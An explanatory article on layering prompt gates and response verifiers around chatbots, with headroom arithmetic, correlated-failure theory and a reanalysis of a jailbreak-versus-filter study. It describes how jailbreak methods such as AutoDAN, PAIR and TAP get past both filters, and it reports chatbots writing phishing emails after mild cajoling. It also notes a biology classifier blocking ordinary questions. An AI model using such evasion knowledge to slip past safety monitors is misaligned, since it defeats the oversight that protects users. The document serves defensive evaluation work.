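# Adding a response verifier behind a prompt gate: what it catches, what it costs and when it is worth having

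## What a prompt gate and a response verifier each check

Companies that offer AI chatbots usually screen prompts or responses because the language model's own safety training doesn't prevent every harmful response. Some people write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse, and others ask for harmful things in harmless-sounding language. A prompt gate is a detector that reads the user's prompt and blocks or flags it before the model answers. A response verifier is a detector that reads the model's draft response before the user receives it. Papers and product documents also call them input filters and output filters, and call either one a guardrail.

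Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as one nested expression:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The gate checks the prompt before it reaches the large language model, and the verifier checks the model's response. Either filter can replace the text with a refusal. To succeed, an attack has to get past the gate, the model's training and the verifier, and the final text still has to contain something harmful.

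### A phishing email for staff training

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email that imitates the company's IT department and gets the reader to type in a password, and says it is for staff training. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a request of this kind as an example. The stated purpose is plausible because firms do send fake phishing emails to their own staff to see who clicks. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes a similar case, in which a security company may want phishing emails to train the classifiers that protect its customers, but a scammer would like the same emails.

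At the gate, the operator has the prompt, usually the earlier conversation, and perhaps some information about the account. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its checks on everything the model reads, including files and search results, and is working to add account trust signals to them. The operator doesn't have the email yet and doesn't know whether the part about staff training is true. A security manager and a scammer can type the same sentence, so no detector can tell them apart from the prompt alone. It can only estimate how often wording like this comes from each.

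The model may then refuse, write a sample with a dummy link and notes for the trainer, or write a polished email ready to send. Reuters tried requests like this on six chatbots in a report that Carrier Management (2025) carried. Grok warned the reporter not to use the email in the real world but wrote it anyway. The other five mostly refused when the request made clear the aim was to defraud elderly people, but all five complied after mild cajoling.

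At the verifier, the operator has the text of the email, so a detector can check whether it impersonates a real institution, whether it asks for credentials, and whether a stranger could send it as it stands. Grok's warning would matter little here, because anyone can delete it. The operator still can't tell who will receive the email.

After the response is delivered, the operator can only review the logs. Neither detector checks whether the email goes to the staff or to the victims.

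### Why intent and harm come apart

An operator can learn from a prompt what the user wants, but the prompt seldom gives the user anything new, since they wrote it themselves. They gain what they lacked from the response. Thota and colleagues make nearly the same point, that adversarial intent tends to be in the prompt and usable harm in the response, and that a detector that reads only one of them can find nothing wrong with it.

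An innocent prompt can get an unsafe response. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo. For the training data, human reviewers labelled 13,997 prompts and the responses to them, and marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as unsafe. There were 678 more unsafe responses than unsafe prompts, so at least 678 pairs, or about 5%, must combine an acceptable prompt with an unsafe response. This figure is not a good estimate for live traffic, because the prompts came from a collection about harmlessness and the team deliberately generated a mix of compliant responses and refusals.

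Some responses look harmless until they are read with the prompt. A short note asking a colleague in accounts to confirm the new bank details by Friday is routine in an office, but if the prompt asked for a message that would trick an accounts clerk, the same note is a tool for fraud. Detectors that read only responses can also raise false alarms. A response that quotes a phishing email to explain its tricks contains the same phrases as a real one, and Thota and colleagues argue that these detectors tend to block such material.

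The response is arguably harder to disguise than the prompt. An attacker can restate the intent as often as they like, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes sophisticated actors presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. But the attacker needs the output to work, which limits how far they can alter it. Consistent with this, Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks evaded the filters, but their overall success fell. The argument is weaker when an attacker spreads a task over several harmless-looking exchanges and assembles the parts later, because no single draft then contains much of the task.

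### The basic measures

Most disputes about these detectors concern a few ratios, which are easier to follow with one set of counts. The numbers below are invented, except for the share of harmful prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports that roughly 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a test set of real messages to a public chatbot demo, are toxic. Suppose a gate screens 10,000 prompts with the same share of toxic prompts.

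| | Gate flags | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Legitimate prompts | 186 | 9,114 | 9,300 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items a detector flags, here 630 of 700, or 90%. The other 70 are missed attacks. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate items it flags, here 186 of 9,300, or 2%. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are harmful, here 7%.

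People tend to neglect the base rate, the share of prompts that are harmful, but it strongly affects how many flags are mistakes. In the table, about 23% of the flags fall on legitimate users. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful, the same gate would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 legitimate prompts. About 96% of its flags would then be mistakes, even though the gate itself is no worse.

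A *threshold* is the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. The Llama Guard detector answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. An operator who flags everything above 0.3 will catch more harm than one who flags everything above 0.8, but will also flag more harmless messages. Anthropic started cautiously with its Fable 5 model, using a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost every biology question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that asking "What is protein?" got a user moved to a weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these biology switches in its tests. Retraining can reduce both missed harm and false alarms, while moving a threshold reduces one at the expense of the other.

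*Attack success rate* is the share of attacks that end in a harmful response reaching the user, and of these measures it is the one whose meaning varies most between papers. Suppose the model would write harmful drafts for 140 of the 700 harmful prompts without the gate, and writes 20 with it. For the same model and gate, one paper could report a success rate of 20% (140 of 700), another 2.9% (20 of 700), and a third 29% (20 of the 70 prompts that got through). Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, count an attack as successful only if both the guardrail and the model's own training fail. Xin and colleagues report the rate without filters separately, and criticize earlier studies for reporting only that rate.

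Deciding which responses count as harmful also takes a judge, and for thousands of responses that judge is another AI model. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of these judges on the same human-labelled responses. In a set of 330 responses without outright refusals, humans counted 73 successful attacks. The precision and F1 score that Mu gives for the judging method from JailbreakBench, a widely used test set, imply that it counted about 85, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel out, the measured success rate rises only from 22% to 26%, even though more than a third of the counted successes are wrong. The judge's list of successful attacks is therefore a poor guide to which attacks a verifier should have caught.

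### The refusals in between

The model between the gate and the verifier refuses a good part of what the gate lets through, though diagrams of these systems tend to omit these refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does include them, listing the model's trained refusals first, then system-level classifiers, then offline detection.

How much this layer stops depends heavily on the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If those rates held for attacks the gate misses, the older model would answer about 41 of every 100 and the newer one 8 or 9. That would cut the verifier's work almost fivefold with no change to either detector. The rates probably don't hold exactly, because prompts subtle enough to pass a gate may also be the ones a model is least likely to refuse,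 and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker. But a verifier very likely has less to catch behind a model that refuses more. In Xin and colleagues' tests on older open models without any filter, one automated method for evolving jailbreak prompts succeeded 17% of the time against Llama-2-7B and 98% of the time against Mistral-7B.

The gate's refusals also lower the base rate for the verifier. In the example above, 9,184 prompts pass the gate and 20 of them, about one in 460, lead to harmful drafts, compared with one in 14 at the gate. A verifier with the gate's error rates would catch 18 of the 20 harmful drafts and flag about 183 harmless ones.

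Anthropic warns in its billing guide for developers that a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model both return the same stop reason, "refusal", and that a separate field shows which classifier fired. An operator who doesn't record that field can count the model's refusals as gate blocks, or the reverse.

### What the detectors are made of

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based ones, and all of these can sit on either side of the model.

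Rules match fixed patterns. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardChain, a prompt-screening system that starts with a rules stage. Rules take almost no compute and work well for content with a known form, which is why OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation alongside its classifiers to detect child sexual abuse material. Rules would be close to useless against a well-written phishing email.

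Small classifiers learn from labelled examples to distinguish allowed text from disallowed text. Anthropic's biology classifiers are a current example, covering both requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. GuardChain's next stage is a tiny classifier that mostly weighs which words and fragments appear in a prompt. On familiar kinds of attack, it matched a much larger detector at about a fifth of the cost. On attacks from sources outside its training data, it let 72% through with high confidence.

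The remaining option is to give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging. Thota and colleagues built their verifier this way, mainly on Google's Gemini-3-Flash. One copy assesses the request, another assesses the response, and a third settles disagreements. Operators can change the policy by editing the instructions, without retraining, but each draft requires several calls to a large model.

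Published comparisons are less useful for choosing a verifier than their titles suggest. Artificial Analysis tested many current detectors on 7,232 items in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, which makes some of the detectors. The test scored only prompts and left the response field empty, so a high ranking is evidence of how well a detector works as a prompt gate, not as a response verifier.

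### From 2023 to present practice

Before the end of 2023, developers who wanted such checks mostly used tools made for moderating online content, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues, at Meta, objected that none of these tools distinguished between the risk from a user and the risk from an AI system's answer. Their model, Llama Guard, released with open weights in December 2023, handled the two as separate tasks with differently worded instructions, and they believed it was the first to do so. Other open models followed, including WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, which labels the prompt, the response and whether the response is a refusal. Tests of the whole pipeline came later. In December 2025, Xin and colleagues presented theirs as the first systematic one for jailbreaks. By then the large developers were building their own detectors,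 including the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic trains from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. They can block a reply before it starts or partway through, and for several kinds of request the system then passes the question to a less capable model.

### What is left for the verifier

If the gate already catches most attacks, few are left for the verifier to catch. In the worked example, the verifier could prevent at most 20 harmful drafts in 10,000 requests, which is its headroom. Those drafts come from attacks that were good enough to get past the gate, and the same pretext may get them past the verifier. For example, a pretext that makes a request look like staff training may make the resulting email look like training material too. A verifier that misses the same attacks as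 the gate adds delay and false alarms but very little safety.

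## Calculating how much harm a verifier can still prevent

### The headroom formula

A response verifier can prevent harm only after three things have already gone wrong: someone has sent an attack, the gate has let it through, and the model has written a harmful draft instead of refusing. Let *a* be the share of requests that are attacks, *m* the gate's miss rate (one minus its recall), and *c* the share of missed attacks that yield a harmful draft. Without a verifier, the share of all requests that end in a harmful response is

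a × m × c

Now suppose a verifier reads every draft and stops a share *r* of the harmful ones. Users still receive a × m × c × (1 − r), so the verifier prevents

a × m × c × r

Because r can't be more than 1, the gain can't be more than a × m × c, which is the headroom. The headroom doesn't depend on the verifier, so an operator can calculate it before choosing one. In the earlier example, a was 7%, m was 10% and c was 20 out of 70, so the headroom was 0.2%, or 20 harmful drafts per 10,000 requests.

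The recall that a developer advertises is usually the wrong value for r, because it is measured on a broad set of harmful responses, while r covers only drafts from attacks that the gate missed. The formula assumes that the verifier reads every draft. If it reads only drafts whose prompts the gate flagged, it can't stop an attack that the gate scored as safe.

It is also easy to forget c, which depends on the model's own refusals. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports counts for each step on two public test sets. Without a gate, the model answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 178 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. With the Jev detector as a prompt gate, the gate blocked 517 of the AdvBench requests and missed 3 (0.6%), of which the model answered 2. On XSTest, the gate blocked 181 prompts and missed 19 (9.5%), of which the model answered 15.

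Every prompt in that test was an attack, so *a* is 1 and the headroom is at most 0.4% on AdvBench and 7.5% on XSTest. These are upper limits because the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, and some of those answers may have been harmless. On AdvBench, a perfect verifier would have stopped at most two harmful responses. AdvBench requests mostly state their purpose outright, so a gate will probably miss more in live use.

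### A million requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its gate has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so it misses 50 attacks and wrongly blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. The model refuses 60% of the missed attacks, which leaves 20 harmful drafts. A verifier with r = 50% stops 10 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly blocks about 989 of the 989,010 legitimate requests that passed the gate.

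If the service's gate had only 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, it would miss 300 attacks, which would lead to 120 harmful drafts. The same verifier would stop 60 of those drafts and still refuse about 989 legitimate requests.

| | Gate with 70% recall | Gate with 95% recall | Gate with 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 300 | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful drafts (the headroom) | 120 | 20 | 4 |
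| Harmful drafts the verifier stops | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| Legitimate requests the verifier refuses | 989 | 989 | 989 |

A better gate leaves the verifier fewer harmful responses to stop, but the verifier still refuses about as many legitimate requests, because almost every draft it reads is legitimate whichever gate is used. Behind the 70% gate, the verifier refuses about 16 legitimate requests for each harmful response it stops. That rises to 99 behind the 95% gate and almost 500 behind the 99% gate. Whether stopping one harmful response justifies 99 refusals depends on how bad the response would have been and whether the operator could prevent it another way with fewer drawbacks.

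A model that refuses more attacks, like a better gate, leaves fewer harmful drafts for the verifier to stop. If the model refused 91.5% of the attacks missed by the 95% gate, matching GPT-6 Astra's test rate, about 4 harmful drafts would reach the verifier instead of 20. The verifier would stop 2 of them and still refuse 989 legitimate requests.

An operator without a verifier would need to review a very large random sample of delivered responses to measure the harm directly instead of using the formula. With 20 harmful responses in a million requests, a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none. It is easier to estimate m and c by running test attacks through the gate and the model, but nobody knows a very well. The benefit is proportional to a, so an operator who is unsure whether a million requests contain 100 attacks or 10,000 is just as unsure whether the verifier would stop 1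 harmful response or 100.

The formula also counts every harmful draft equally, so an operator who mainly fears one rare, severe kind of harm should run the calculation for that kind alone, with its own a, m, c and r. A verifier may be justified by headroom of one draft a year if that draft could help someone make a pathogen, while headroom of thousands may not be enough if the drafts are only mildly rude.

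The formula also counts requests, not people. In the example, an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding without the verifier (5% × 40%) and a 1% chance with it. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts and the chance of success stays the same each time. The probability of at least one success is then about 64% without the verifier and about 40% with it. So the verifier halves the number of harmful responses but reduces the number of persistent attackers who eventually get one by less than half. In practice, attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success, but operators can lower it by closing accounts after repeated flags.

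### Why the gate's misses are harder to catch

The 50% in the example was assumed, and r is hard to guess. The usual shortcut is to take the verifier's overall recall and assume that its misses are independent of the gate's. Much of the case for defence in depth, or stacking several imperfect protections, depends on this assumption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It then states that if the layers fail independently, the probability of an attack getting past all of them is the product of their individual miss probabilities. Two detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4%.

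Suppose instead that 10% of attacks fool both detectors every time, and that each of the other attacks fools each detector with probability 1/9. Each detector still misses 20% (the 10%, plus a ninth of the other 90%), so a test of either one alone would give the same result as before. Together, though, they miss

10% + 90% × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 11%

A third detector of the same sort would bring this down to 10.1%, and no number of them would ever get it below 10%.

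The effect on r is large. The second detector catches 80% of all attacks but only 44% of those the first missed, and a third would catch only 9% of those the first two missed. If the verifier is the second detector, using its overall recall in the headroom formula would overstate its benefit by almost a factor of two.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the reason with a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one pump has failed to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely than usual to fail. In Littlewood's extreme case, all pumps of a type fail in 10% of conditions and none fail in the rest. Two pumps then fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single pump fails, whereas independent pumps would fail together 1% of the time. Similarly, when the gate misses an attack, that is evidence that the attack is hard, and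 a hard attack is more likely to fool the verifier too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of stacked defences, write the general case for two detectors that judge the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, higher if they tend to coincide), then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

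When both detectors have the same miss rate, the verifier's recall on attacks the gate misses equals its overall recall times (1 − ρ). In the example where 10% of attacks always succeed, ρ is 0.44, and 80% × 0.56 gives the same 44%. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that a second layer is still useful when the correlation is positive. It helps whenever it blocks something the first layer admits, but by less than the product would suggest.

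The same correlation lowers r more when the gate is strong. Suppose a gate misses 5% of attacks and a verifier misses 20% of all attacks. If their misses were independent, r would be 80%. With ρ at 0.17, r drops to about 50%, the figure in the million-request example. At 0.46 it reaches zero, because the verifier then misses everything the gate misses. Behind a gate that misses 30%, the same verifier with ρ at 0.17 would have an r of about 70%. The table above holds r at 50% for every gate, so it probably understates how fast a verifier loses value as the gate improves. ρ may differ between gates, but a good gate tends to remove the easy attacks first, which leaves harder ones for the verifier.

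The size of such correlations in practice depends on the pair of detectors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested detectors that screen the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions together missed 5.2%, rather than the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The misses of one of those judges and a set of fixed rules were close to independent.

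### The theory of correlated verifiers

Developers often pass a model's answer through several checks and return it only if all of them accept it. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) covers checks that err independently. The odds that an answer is correct are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Each check that accepts the answer multiplies those odds by the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If every check accepts all correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, each acceptance multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Starting from even odds, five acceptances make the answer 99.8% likely to be right.

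Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops the assumption of independence. (A harness is the software that chains a model's calls together, and a cascade is a series of checks, all of which an answer must pass.) Each wrong answer has its own false-accept rate α, the probability that a check accepts it. Han calls this rate latent because nobody observes it directly. α might be near 0 for a glaring error and near 1 for a subtle one.

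The derivation is short. A wrong answer with rate α passes k checks with probability αᵏ. Averaged over all the wrong answers the model produces, the probability of passing is E[αᵏ], where E stands for the average. Han first assumes, for simplicity, that every correct answer passes. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after k checks = starting odds ÷ E[αᵏ]

If every wrong answer had the same α, this would reduce to the Odds Law. When α varies, the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average, so more errors get past two checks than would if the checks were independent. The gap widens with every further check. Han's main result is that the logarithm of the odds is concave in the number of checks, so each check adds less evidence than the one before.

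Because of survivorship, the errors left after several checks are mostly those with a high α. Earlier checks have already removed the others, so later checks mostly receive errors that are likely to pass them too.

Han works out a case in which half the answers are wrong at the start, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are still wrong.

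| Checks passed | If independent | With correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

An operator who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 20 with five checks and about 3,000 with ten. In this example, α follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is larger when nearly undetectable errors are rarer. Here b is about 1.63, so doubling the number of checks, when there are already many, cuts failures to about a third. If the checks were independent, going from five to ten would cut failures by a factor of about 400.

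Checks have a blind spot if α equals 1 for some share of the wrong answers, and no number of checks can remove those answers. With a 10% blind spot, as in the example of the two detectors, all the checks together can improve the odds that an answer is correct at most tenfold. An answer that started at even odds therefore never gets above a 91% chance of being correct.

Han also lets the checks reject correct answers. In some cases, more checks then make the results worse because they remove correct answers faster than subtle errors. In one example, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. Adding a verifier that blocks drafts can't increase the number of harmful responses, but it does increase the number of legitimate users who get a refusal, a drawback the million-request example already includes.

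The evidence for the theory is thin so far. Han tested it on 4,000 synthetic cases generated from the theory's own assumptions. A model fitted to eight verdicts per case predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, while the independence formula predicted 99.8%. The true figure was 95.3%. This tests the fitting method well, but it doesn't show whether real detectors behave as the theory assumes. Han says the measurement on real models is still in progress.

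### What carries over to a gate and a verifier

The largest errors in Han's table come from long cascades, and a gate and a verifier are only two detectors. Han notes that correlation doesn't affect the first gate, but does affect any extrapolation from it to the whole cascade. With two checks, the failure rate is 1.6 times what it would be if they were independent. The second check then catches 49% of what the first one missed instead of 70%, which is still a real loss for someone deciding whether to add it. Operators who run several classifiers on each side of the model have a longer cascade and more reason to worry.

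The survivorship argument also applies well to the verifier, with an extra round of selection, because a harmful draft reaches it only if the attack got past the gate and then the model's training. If the verifier is a copy of the model that wrote the draft, it may repeat the same misjudgement. Han cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, even though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

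Han's assumption that the checks are interchangeable doesn't carry over to a gate and a verifier. His theory uses a single α per error, which is enough for repeated calls to one verifier, or for verifiers from one family with the same blind spots. But a gate reads the prompt and a verifier reads the draft, so the same attack can be hard for one and easy for the other. Han accepts that detectors of different kinds need a separate α each, and offers the single-α version as a first approximation. This approximation is pessimistic because it makes the correlation proportional to the variance of α, which can't be negative, so it can't represent a pair that does better than independent checks would.

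An older formula does have room for it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, considered two different systems, A and B, that watch a computer network for intruders. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that A misses a particular attack x, and Q_A its average over all attacks, and define θ_B and Q_B in the same way. If the two systems' misses are independent for any one given attack, then over the whole mix of attacks

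P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B.

Suppose half of the attacks hide a harmful purpose behind an innocent-sounding prompt, and the other half ask for the answer in a form that obscures its content. The gate misses 35% of the first kind and 5% of the second, and the verifier's rates are the reverse, so each misses 20% overall. Together they miss 1.75% of each half (35% × 5%), compared with 4% for independent detectors, and the verifier catches 91% of what the gate misses. If both detectors instead missed 35% of the same half and 5% of the other, they would jointly miss 6.25% of all attacks, and the verifier would catch only 69% of the gate's misses. Each detector has an overall recall of 80% in all these cases, so an operator who knows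 only that figure can't tell which case applies.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. These measurements also give a worst case, because two detectors can't jointly miss more attacks of a type than the better one misses alone. In the example with opposite strengths, the better detector for each half misses 5% of it, so r is at least 75% even if the misses within each type overlap completely.

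A verifier that reads the response can be strong where the prompt gate is weak, because a working answer is harder to disguise than a request, but this isn't guaranteed. If the verifier also reads the prompt, a persuasive pretext there can mislead both. Using a different company's model for the verifier may not prevent such shared failures either. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

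The gate and the verifier usually also enforce the same written policy, so a gap in the policy affects both. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar failure in software for a satellite catalogue. Two checks with different programming languages and data structures agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong because both checks relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Likewise, if a fraud policy never mentions fake invoices, a gate that passes a request for one and a verifier that passes the finished invoice are both working as designed.

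Researchers often attack each defence separately and record which harmful requests get through. As Alotaibi and Ahmed explain, this shows whether the same requests can succeed against both defences, but the prompts that succeeded were different. A prompt written to get past one defence may fail against the other, so neither the product of the two published success rates nor the overlap between the two lists of requests gives the success rate for a pipeline in which one prompt has to get past both. An operator can instead measure r directly, on harmful drafts that the model wrote in response to attacks the gate actually missed.

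Even a careful measurement of r holds only for the mix of attacks at the time, because attackers can change that mix. In the earlier example, 10% of attacks always fool both detectors. If more attackers learn of these attacks and they become half of the total, the gate's miss rate rises from 20% to 56% and r falls from 44% to 9%, even though neither detector has changed. The headroom almost triples, assuming c stays the same, but the share of all attacks that the verifier stops falls from 9% to about 5%.

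## How much output filters catch of what input filters miss

The headroom formula uses r, the share of harmful drafts that the verifier stops when the gate has missed the attack. Studies seldom report r. Most give separate detection rates for prompts and responses, and neither is r. Xin and colleagues also published the share of attacks that neither detector flagged, which makes it possible to estimate r.

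### The test by Xin and colleagues

The team merged five public collections of harmful requests, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 requests covering ten kinds of misuse, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for a bomb-making tutorial is a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

The harmful requests were then disguised with ten published attack methods and sent to seven target models. Five were small open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), and two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful only if the response got a 10.

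The six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Prompt-Guard (Meta's small detector for jailbreaks), InjecGuard (a similar detector trained to raise fewer false alarms), o3 and GradSafe. The team asked o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, whether a text described harmful behaviour. GradSafe looks at how a prompt affects a model's internal gradients, so it can't check responses. The other five filters checked both prompts and responses, and they read the responses without the prompts.

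For each filter, the input detection rate is the share of attacks whose prompt it flags, the output detection rate is the share whose response it flags, and the pass rate is the share for which it flags neither. The output detection rate covers every response, including responses to prompts that a gate would have blocked, so it is usually too optimistic as an estimate of r. What an operator needs is

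share of the gate's misses caught = 1 − pass rate ÷ (1 − input detection rate)

This equals r only if nearly every attack gets a harmful response. Otherwise, many of the "misses" are attacks that the model refused.

### Llama Guard behind Llama Guard

One of the attack methods, AutoDAN, evolves prompts over many generations and succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B without filters. Llama Guard flagged 67% of the prompts and 81% of the responses, and 13% of the attacks got past both checks. The output filter therefore caught 20 of the 33 percentage points that the gate missed, or about 61%. If the two checks' misses had been independent, only about 6% of the attacks would have got past both (33% × 19%).

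The table does the same for every usable Llama Guard row in which at least 86% of attacks succeeded and the gate missed more than 1%. In PAIR, a second AI model keeps rewriting the prompt after seeing the target's replies. TAP does this too, but explores several rewrites at once. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded rates Xin and colleagues published.

| Target and attack | Success without filters | Prompts flagged | Responses flagged | Neither flagged | Neither, if independent | Gate's misses caught |
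|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% | 6% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% | 3% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, TAP | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% | 4% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | 86% | 71% | 81% | 10% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TAP | 98% | 83% | 80% | 9% | 3% | 47% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 88% | 76% | 83% | 9% | 4% | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B, TAP | 88% | 84% | 70% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

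As an output filter, Llama Guard flagged 69% to 83% of all responses but caught only 31% to 66% of the gate's misses. In every row, about two or three times as many attacks got past both checks as would have if the checks' misses were independent. The correlation between the misses (ρ in the earlier formula) works out at roughly 0.25 to 0.41. In the earlier example, ρ was 0.17, and the verifier caught 50% of the attacks missed by a gate with 95% recall (r = 50%). With ρ at 0.3, the same verifier would catch about 28% of that gate's misses.

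These estimates are rough. In the PAIR row, the gate missed about 54 prompts, and because of rounding, the output filter could have caught anywhere from 24% to 37% of them. Harmless responses add more uncertainty, because PAIR failed 6% of the time. If all of those failures were among the attacks that neither filter flagged, the output filter caught up to 57% of the harmful drafts. For TAP on Mistral-7B, Xin and colleagues also reported that 12 of every 13 attacks missed by the gate succeeded, which narrows the range for r to between 33% and 42%.

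The published tables also contain some errors. According to one row for GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 92% of the prompts but 21% of the attacks got past both checks, which is impossible because at most 8% got past the first. A few other cells duplicate figures from another row. The Llama Guard figures used here have neither problem, but it isn't clear which version of Llama Guard produced them. The paper describes the original model, built on Llama 2, but links to Llama Guard 3.

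OpenAI's moderation service did much worse as an output filter when it was also the prompt gate. On TAP attacks against Mistral-7B, it flagged 71% of the prompts and 34% of the responses, but almost all of those responses came from prompts it had already flagged. The gate missed 29% of the attacks and 28% got past both checks, so the output filter caught about 3% of the gate's misses. On AutoDAN attacks against the same model, it caught about 27% of the misses.

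InjecGuard's misses, by contrast, were close to independent of the gate's, but it still wasn't a useful verifier. With AutoDAN on Mistral-7B, it flagged 14% of all responses and caught 14% of the gate's misses. A low correlation means only that a verifier's recall on the gate's misses is about the same as its overall recall, which was poor here.

All of these pairs use the same detector on both prompts and responses. Xin and colleagues didn't report mixed pairs, such as Llama Guard on prompts and o3 on responses, and the separate detection rates aren't enough to work out how well a mixed pair would perform.

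### When low output detection means the model refused

Llama Guard flagged 76% of Mistral-7B's responses to PAIR attacks but only 6% of Llama-2-7B's. Most of that difference comes from how the models responded. PAIR succeeded 94% of the time against Mistral-7B and 25% of the time against Llama-2-7B, which mostly refused or gave useless answers. Flagging a refusal is a false positive, so operators should want a low detection rate on refusals.

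In the most extreme case, an attack based on nested fictional scenes never drew a fully harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, by GPT-4's ratings. Llama Guard flagged none of the responses, and 12% of the attacks got past both checks, but neither figure means that a fully harmful answer reached the user.

Xin and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks that succeed against the two Llama models are stealthier, because pass rates for those models tend to be higher. Refusals probably explain part of the difference, since the pass rate counts a refused attack as undetected. A model that refuses more can therefore make its filters look worse.

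Even when an attack succeeds fairly often, harmless responses can leave a verifier's catch rate very uncertain. On Mistral-7B, an attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside an innocuous task succeeded 85% of the time. As a prompt gate, Llama Guard missed 15 of every 100 prompts, and as a verifier it flagged 8 of the 15 responses. Only 10 of those 15 responses were harmful, and the published figures don't show how many of the 10 were flagged. The verifier could have caught between 3 and 8 of the 10 harmful responses, or 30% to 80%.

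But refusals don't always explain a low flag rate on responses. One attack, which spreads its request over several turns of conversation, succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4o. Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the responses, so it can't have caught more than about a quarter of the successful attacks. o3 flagged 39%. Xin and colleagues conclude that the final harmful output remains detectable. That may be true for o3, but Llama Guard stopped this attack mainly at the prompt gate, where it flagged 95% of the prompts.

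### Filters that leave almost nothing to catch

The study's main finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak technique. Prompt-Guard makes this easy to achieve because it flagged nearly all the attack prompts, but it also flagged every harmless one, even though the team had set its threshold at 0.99. A gate like this would leave almost no missed attacks for a verifier to catch, but it would also make the service unusable.

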